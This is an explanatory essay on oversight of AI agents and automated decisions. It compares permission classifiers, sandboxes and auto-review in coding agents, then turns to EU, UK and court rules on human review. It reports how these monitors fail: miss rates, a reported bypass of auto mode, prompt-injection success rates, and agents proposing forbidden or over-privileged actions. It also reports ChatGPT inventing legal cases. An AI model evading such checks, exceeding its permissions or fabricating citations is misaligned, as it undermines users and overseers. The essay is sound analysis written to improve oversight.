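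Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch, and gave the checkers the same actions again. Claude Code's checker now missed 8% of forbidden actions instead of 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of permitted actions instead of 42%. The other two checkers also improved. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

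The added sentences came from the answer key and were complete, but real users will forget things. The benchmark also leaves its requests vague on purpose. Still, the experiment suggests that a person's attention is better used giving such details at the start than approving commands one at a time. The programmer at the weather service knows which branches belong to colleagues, and can say so once instead of having to notice the wrong name in the fortieth approval prompt.

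A stronger model did not make Claude Code's checker reliable. When Yang and colleagues tried one, the checker's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model had declined to answer all 197 requests that reached the detailed second stage, and Claude Code blocks any action that receives no verdict. Wrongful blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134, so the catch rate alone would have been misleading.

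### A sandbox before the reviewer

OpenAI's Codex runs its agent's commands inside a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment in which the computer itself enforces fixed limits on which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. The agent needs approval only to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

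Either the user or a second AI agent can approve an agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, using a second agent changes who reviews the actions but leaves the sandbox the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer should be separate from the working agent, because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

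In one example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use stayed within the sandbox, so nobody reviewed them. In manual mode, the user would have faced prompts for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went too far.

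OpenAI and Anthropic both let routine work through without review and send the rest to a model. OpenAI's reviewer receives the output of the agent's commands and the agent's visible messages. Anthropic's classifier receives neither, and Anthropic found that adding them made it worse at detecting actions that went too far.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that either including or omitting command output can be right. With the original vague requests, adding output did not reduce misses, which went from 58% to 62% across ten model settings. Once the requests stated the limits, adding output cut misses from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show whose job it is, so a checker told that the agent may cancel only the user's jobs still has to look up the owner. Without that rule, the owner's name doesn't help. But output also brings in outside text, and AI auditors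 have trusted false notes that they could have refuted from the code.

The two products also treat a user's override differently. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users waive that kind of denial. Codex also ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. At the same point, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval, so the decision passes to the user after the classifier has objected repeatedly.

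Codex's reviewer rates both how far the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. Its weakness is that it sometimes approves actions that it has rated as having little authorisation. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, with the limits stated, it correctly gave that rating to 76 of 84 forbidden actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, nearly always noting that the effect was small or reversible.

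### A classifier, a person or a fixed limit

The case for letting a classifier approve actions rests on what people do without one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks turned off, and testers who saw prompts approved most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic describes the classifier's 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for someone who had turned the checks off and "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 1,053-tester study suggests that fewer people review every action carefully than believe they do.

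Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Some customers follow a similar practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health keep control of messages to other people, which they cannot unsend.

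This advice is in tension with Anthropic's own study, in which even fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Unlike the testers, the engineer at Gusto chooses when to review, knows the system, and will have to repair it if he makes a mistake. These are good reasons to expect him to catch more, but Anthropic hasn't measured the catch rate for people in his position.

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode can lower the catch rate, because the first gate that applies usually decides. If a team adds an ask rule that requires a person to approve every deployment, a command that matches the rule apparently goes to that person instead of the classifier. If the person reviews no better than the testers did, the catch rate for the team's most dangerous commands falls from 89% to about 14%. To get the combined 89.6%, the person and the classifier both have to review the same command,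 and either has to be able to stop it.

The programmer Simon Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach. When auto mode first appeared, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning they may treat the same action differently on different occasions. Yang and colleagues found this variation in Claude Code's checker, which missed 13, then 10, then 16 of the same 24 actions over three rounds. A sandbox with no route to the shared server blocks the deletion of shared branches every time.

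After the August study, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read, than about accidental damage. The two risks call for different standards, because a check with an 11% miss rate still prevents most accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

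In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Much of this result is due to the models themselves. Even with all permission checks off, the attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and attacks tailored to the current system might succeed more often.

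Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he relayed an outside researcher's report of getting past auto mode and agreed that only a sandbox is safe where an attack is possible. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the company's own reviewer, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

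Fixed limits have drawbacks too. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and work that requires the network breaks the isolation. Simple rules also can't express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that programmers write for Claude Code and estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce at most 16.6% of them. Checks by human annotators suggest that even this figure is much too high. A typical instruction that the controls can't enforce is "Never commit secrets", because a permission rule can match a command or a file name but can't tell whether the text inside the file is a secret.

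A classifier can sometimes detect when an agent's action goes beyond the request. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the account, and a classifier stopped it after comparing the role with the request. A fixed rule against that role would also block the administrator who needs it.

The two approaches combine well, and OpenAI uses both for its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, so the reviewer handles only what the fixed rules leave open. Willison has worked on tools for enforcing fixed rules. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends its code inside to run. The sandbox can restrict which sites that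 code contacts, and can supply passwords to those sites without showing them to the agent, so the agent can't leak them even if a classifier or a tired programmer misjudges its commands.

Limits like these work best on powers that the task doesn't require. The weather service can easily block an agent that tidies up code from using the system that sends messages to phones, but an agent whose job is to send the warnings needs that system. A fixed rule can cap the number of districts and compare the text with the approved version. However, a false warning for one district, correctly formatted and sent through the proper channel, breaks no limit on access, so someone or something still has to compare the warning with the forecast.

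## What the law counts as human review

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it. Disclosure isn't required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act therefore doesn't require the weather service to compare an AI-written warning with the forecast before sending it, because the service can label the text instead of checking it.

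### Check it or label it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media. The institute has to label the warning unless someone has reviewed it. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

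The Commission takes *human review* to mean that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of a text, at minimum by checking its facts. *Editorial control* means that a responsible editor or publisher can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. Either is enough, so an academic peer reviewer who can only recommend rejection still counts.

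Spell-checking, an editorial policy, automated review and cursory approval don't count as human review, so an officer who approves drafts unread earns no exemption from labelling. But the Commission's test concerns the kind of check, not how well it works. A weather service that used an AI judge to catch 90% of faulty drafts would have to label its warnings, while one whose officer conscientiously compared every draft with the forecast and caught 15% would not.

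The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Text | Label required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves, with a civil protection agency responsible | No | A person reviewed it and an agency answers for it |
| AI summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control | No | The publisher holds editorial responsibility |
| AI-supported translation of an article, reviewed by a person | No | The review covered the translation |
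| AI articles that another AI edits and a person checks for grammar | Yes | Nobody examined the substance |
| Self-published AI book on climate change that nobody competent reviewed | Yes | No review |
| A chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see | No | The text isn't published |

The first example mentions only that an official approves the warning. An agency could read this as allowing approval by a single click, although the Commission rules out cursory approval elsewhere in the guidelines.

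A review also stops counting if AI changes the text substantively after the editor signs off. If the officer approves the warning and a model then shortens it and drops the districts, the service has to review the new version or label it. The law therefore limits an approval to one version of a text, but only when AI makes the changes. The exemption still applies if a new forecast arrives after the approval and makes the unchanged warning wrong. The Commission doesn't define "substantive". Changing "gusts of 110 km/h" to "gusts of up to 110 km/h" alters what the forecast claims, even though it looks like polishing.

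### Who holds editorial responsibility

The second condition for the exemption is editorial responsibility, which means that somebody holds the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, including for the review. EU media law uses the same term for effective control over what a media service publishes and how it organises it, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the two definitions consistently, but it treats the AI Act's as a separate concept that can also apply to a company or public agency outside the media.

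The responsible party can be an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company, so there may be no single employee who answers for the text. The publisher must make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find. That could improve accuracy more than the label does, since a reader who spots an invented quotation would know where to report it.

Publishers can demonstrate compliance by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Media organisations that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff they devote to review. They don't have to document the review of any individual text.

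An inspector can therefore confirm that a publisher has a policy and employs reviewers, but not whether anyone read a particular article. Requiring a log of every review would burden small publishers, and a regulator that could demand the logs might learn about a newspaper's sources. Without logs, however, false claims of review are hard to detect. The maximum fine for failing to label is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Even that is a weak deterrent if nobody can show that the review didn't happen.

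### What a missing label tells readers

Readers can learn very little about a text's accuracy from whether it carries an AI label. Signatories to the Code acknowledge that disclosure is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. If there is no label, readers can't infer the origin either, because a person may have written the text, or AI may have written it and a person reviewed it.

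A missing label doesn't always mean a person was involved, either. If the law authorises police to use AI for preventing crime, they can publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without reviewing or labelling it. The warning would look the same as one an officer had checked.

The error rate of AI-written text that a person has reviewed depends on the reviewer. Warnings reviewed by a careful duty officer and those reviewed by a lax one both go out unlabelled, and readers can't tell them apart.

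A label is somewhat more informative, since it suggests that the publisher couldn't or didn't want to claim the exemption. But a cautious publisher can also label text that it has reviewed thoroughly. If readers avoid labelled articles, that publisher loses readers by being open, while a less scrupulous competitor can claim the exemption after only glancing at the text. The rule rewards thorough review only as far as regulators can distinguish it from a glance.

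### When a credit score is the decision

The law sets a stricter standard for human involvement when an output is used to make a decision about a particular person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

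In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a lender to avoid this rule by having an employee press the button that refuses the loan. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and it described its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

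The court found that SCHUFA's scoring met Article 22's three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. Second, the decision has to be based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

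The second step makes the bank's employee irrelevant. The court tested for automation at the point where SCHUFA calculated the score, so a person who enters the process later can't make that calculation less automated.

The court also had a practical reason. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand that information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. She couldn't get it from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

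The score SCHUFA sends is only a signal, and it becomes the decision if the lender defers to it. The same score would not be a decision if the lender gave it little weight, so SCHUFA's legal duties depend, oddly, on how its customers behave.

Courts also need a way to tell whether a reviewer deferred to a score or independently agreed with it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have followed the score, or they may have studied each applicant's income and debts and reached the same conclusion because the score is accurate. The 97% fits both explanations. Cases where the other evidence favors the applicant are more informative. If the bank also refuses applicants with low scores and excellent finances, it is probably following the score.

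OQ seems to have been such an applicant. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she wanted to borrow €5,000, had no negative payment entries and had met her mortgage commitments. SCHUFA scored her at 85.96%, which the lender, TeamBank, classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many. But in November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, partly because TeamBank had developed a special scoring model for the type of loan she wanted.

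The Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA must explain which data produced OQ's score, rank them by influence and show how changes to them would alter it. SCHUFA can keep its formula secret. An applicant can use this kind of explanation to check the data behind her score, such as a debt she has already repaid.

### Who has to prove deference

German courts disagree about whether an applicant has to prove that a credit score determined a lender's decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a lender who pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich reject any general presumption and require specific proof that the score determined the individual decision.

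Paying for a score shows that a lender finds it useful, not that the lender follows it. But the higher courts ask for evidence that applicants rarely have. An applicant sees a refusal letter, while the lender knows how much weight it gave the score and how it treated other applicants. A rebuttable presumption that lenders follow the score puts the burden of proof on SCHUFA, which can at least ask its customers for that information.

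Some cases clearly involve no human review. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier, received a confirmation and was rejected about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. In September 2025 it barred the credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent. It accepted the supplier's automated screening as necessary for entering into a contract but reprimanded the supplier for not explaining the screening. A company can therefore lawfully decide without human review if it meets one of the exceptions and provides the safeguards.

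Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), restated the SCHUFA test in June. Under that test, the result of automated processing can have the effect Article 22 requires if it plays a decisive role in a third party's decision. The sums at stake have also grown. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

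### An algorithm that advisers could overrule

Another Austrian case had the opposite outcome. The public employment service built an algorithm called AMAS, which estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as age, gender, education and health. It sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. People in the lowest group could get most support measures but not expensive specialised training. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020.

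In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that AMAS complies with Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing their chances. They could correct the algorithm's estimate, and sometimes had to. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections. Advisers could also see the reasons for a jobseeker's classification and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible.

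The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that the service had trained its advisers, tracked how often they changed the estimates, and could intervene if advisers routinely accepted them. It found no indication that advisers would treat the estimates as decisive despite those measures.

That reasoning is only partly convincing. Training, instructions and the power to overrule show that advisers could disagree, but not that they would notice when they should. The lack of visible deference is also weak evidence, because the record looks the same whether an adviser deferred to the estimate or agreed with it. The interviews are a better argument, because they gave advisers information the algorithm lacked, such as a jobseeker's motivation, debts or housing problems. With that information, an adviser might catch an error that someone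 who saw only the estimate would miss.

### The UK's test, candidate by candidate

Since February 2026, UK law has explicitly defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the wider reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Organisations can now automate many more decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

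The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved, which goes beyond the EU Code's provisions for publishers. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case.

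Spot checks aren't enough, because every case that nobody checks is still an automated decision. An employer could re-examine a random tenth of its rejections and get a good estimate of how often the software is wrong. That would be a useful review of the system, but the other nine tenths of the rejected applicants still wouldn't have had a human decision.

The ICO found the same problem in processes that appeared to have a human in the loop. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their recruitment software only supported decisions. In its case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the ambers and rejects the reds after a glance. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the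 button.

The click therefore has different legal meanings for two candidates in the same process. This result is sensible because the manager focused on candidates the software had marked green and could catch a weak one among them, but had almost no chance of noticing a strong candidate wrongly marked red.

An employer can fix this by reviewing everyone or by admitting that the rejections are automated and applying the safeguards. Reviewing 1,000 applicants at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. The second option takes far less time if few people ask for a review, but most rejected candidates don't know whether the software was wrong about them. Suppose 90 of 900 rejections are wrong and a tenth of the rejected candidates ask for a review. If the wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the others, even a perfect reviewer will correct only about nine of the 90 mistakes.

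These duties fall on the organisation that uses an output to make a decision about someone, even if another company built the tool (Arnold & Porter, *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the court placed duties on the company that produced the score. Some details may still change in the UK. The ICO consulted on its draft until the end of May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter expect the statutory code in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

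### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The AI Act's broadest rule on human oversight is Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

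Awareness of AI errors is a modest remedy, since warnings reduced people's deference to AI in experiments but did not eliminate it. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. Separate verification matters because a second check adds little if the first checker has told the second what to expect.

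These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in decisions about individuals.

Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued against relying on them. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of the software by pointing to the person who supervises it. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for whether the software should be used at all.

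The AMAS ruling shows how this can happen. The algorithm recorded education on a three-point scale and used gender as an input. The authority had stopped the system, and the advisers' role made it lawful again with no change to the calculation. Green's first objection is weaker here than it would be for a clerk who sees only a score, because the advisers met the jobseekers. The second still applies, because the advisers' ability to correct individual estimates doesn't show that the agency should sort people with this algorithm.

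Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. For AMAS, the evidence could come from giving advisers files with planted errors and counting how many they correct. Neither Article 14 nor the UK test requires such a test of reviewers.

The human overseer may also take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected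 and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A duty officer with 300 drafts a week and time to read 100 is in a similar position. If a false warning goes out, the log will record that the officer approved it, but not that the service tripled the number of drafts without hiring anyone. The ICO's criteria offer some protection, since an organisation can't claim meaningful involvement by a reviewer who lacks authority or training. The criteria don't mention time, but a reviewer without enough time can hardly consider the relevant data in every case.

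### Whether a signature makes people check

One argument for naming a responsible person is that it gives somebody a reason to check. If nobody is responsible for an error, everyone can assume that somebody else looked, as the AI agents did when they divided the sepsis program among themselves. Elish's objection concerns people who lack control, so the answer may be to give the responsible person enough time and authority rather than to name nobody.

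US federal courts are a good test of this defence, because if a signature reliably makes people check their work anywhere, it should do so there. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The court can fine a lawyer who signs without that inquiry. Opposing lawyers have a motive to look for mistakes, and anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute whether a cited case exists.

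In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, a lawyer had signed a brief without looking up any of the cases it cited. A colleague had used ChatGPT for the research, and several of the cases didn't exist. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce copies, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The researcher said he hadn't realised that the tool could make up cases, and the signer had relied on him. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

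Two years later, when few lawyers could plead ignorance, the California appeal court fined one $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). The lawyer had written the briefs, used ChatGPT to improve them, checked the results with other AI tools and filed them without rereading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Under the Commission's guidelines for published text, any earlier human review would have stopped counting once ChatGPT rewrote the draft, and the automated checks wouldn't have replaced it.

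A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, lists more than a thousand court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of lawyers. It isn't a failure rate either, because it leaves out filings whose authors did check and inventions that no court noticed. These decisions show that a signature doesn't guarantee checking, but they can't show how much more often lawyers would file invented cases if they didn't have to sign.

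A simple calculation suggests why the incentive to check fails for some people. Suppose looking up every case in a brief takes $100 worth of a lawyer's time, and getting caught with an invented one costs $10,000 in fines and lost work. If the lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the brief contains an invented case and a 50% chance that someone would notice, the expected loss from not checking is only $50, so skipping the check looks worthwhile. If the lawyer put the chance of an invented case at 10%, the expected loss would be $500, more than the check costs. The incentive created by having to sign the brief therefore depends on how likely the lawyer thinks an invented case is, and a long run of accurate answers from the tool lowers that estimate.

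Raising the fine would help, and so would making detection more likely. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers apparently didn't realise that the quotations were fabricated until the court raised the matter. The court refused their request to have the other side pay their legal fees, partly because they hadn't reported the problem.
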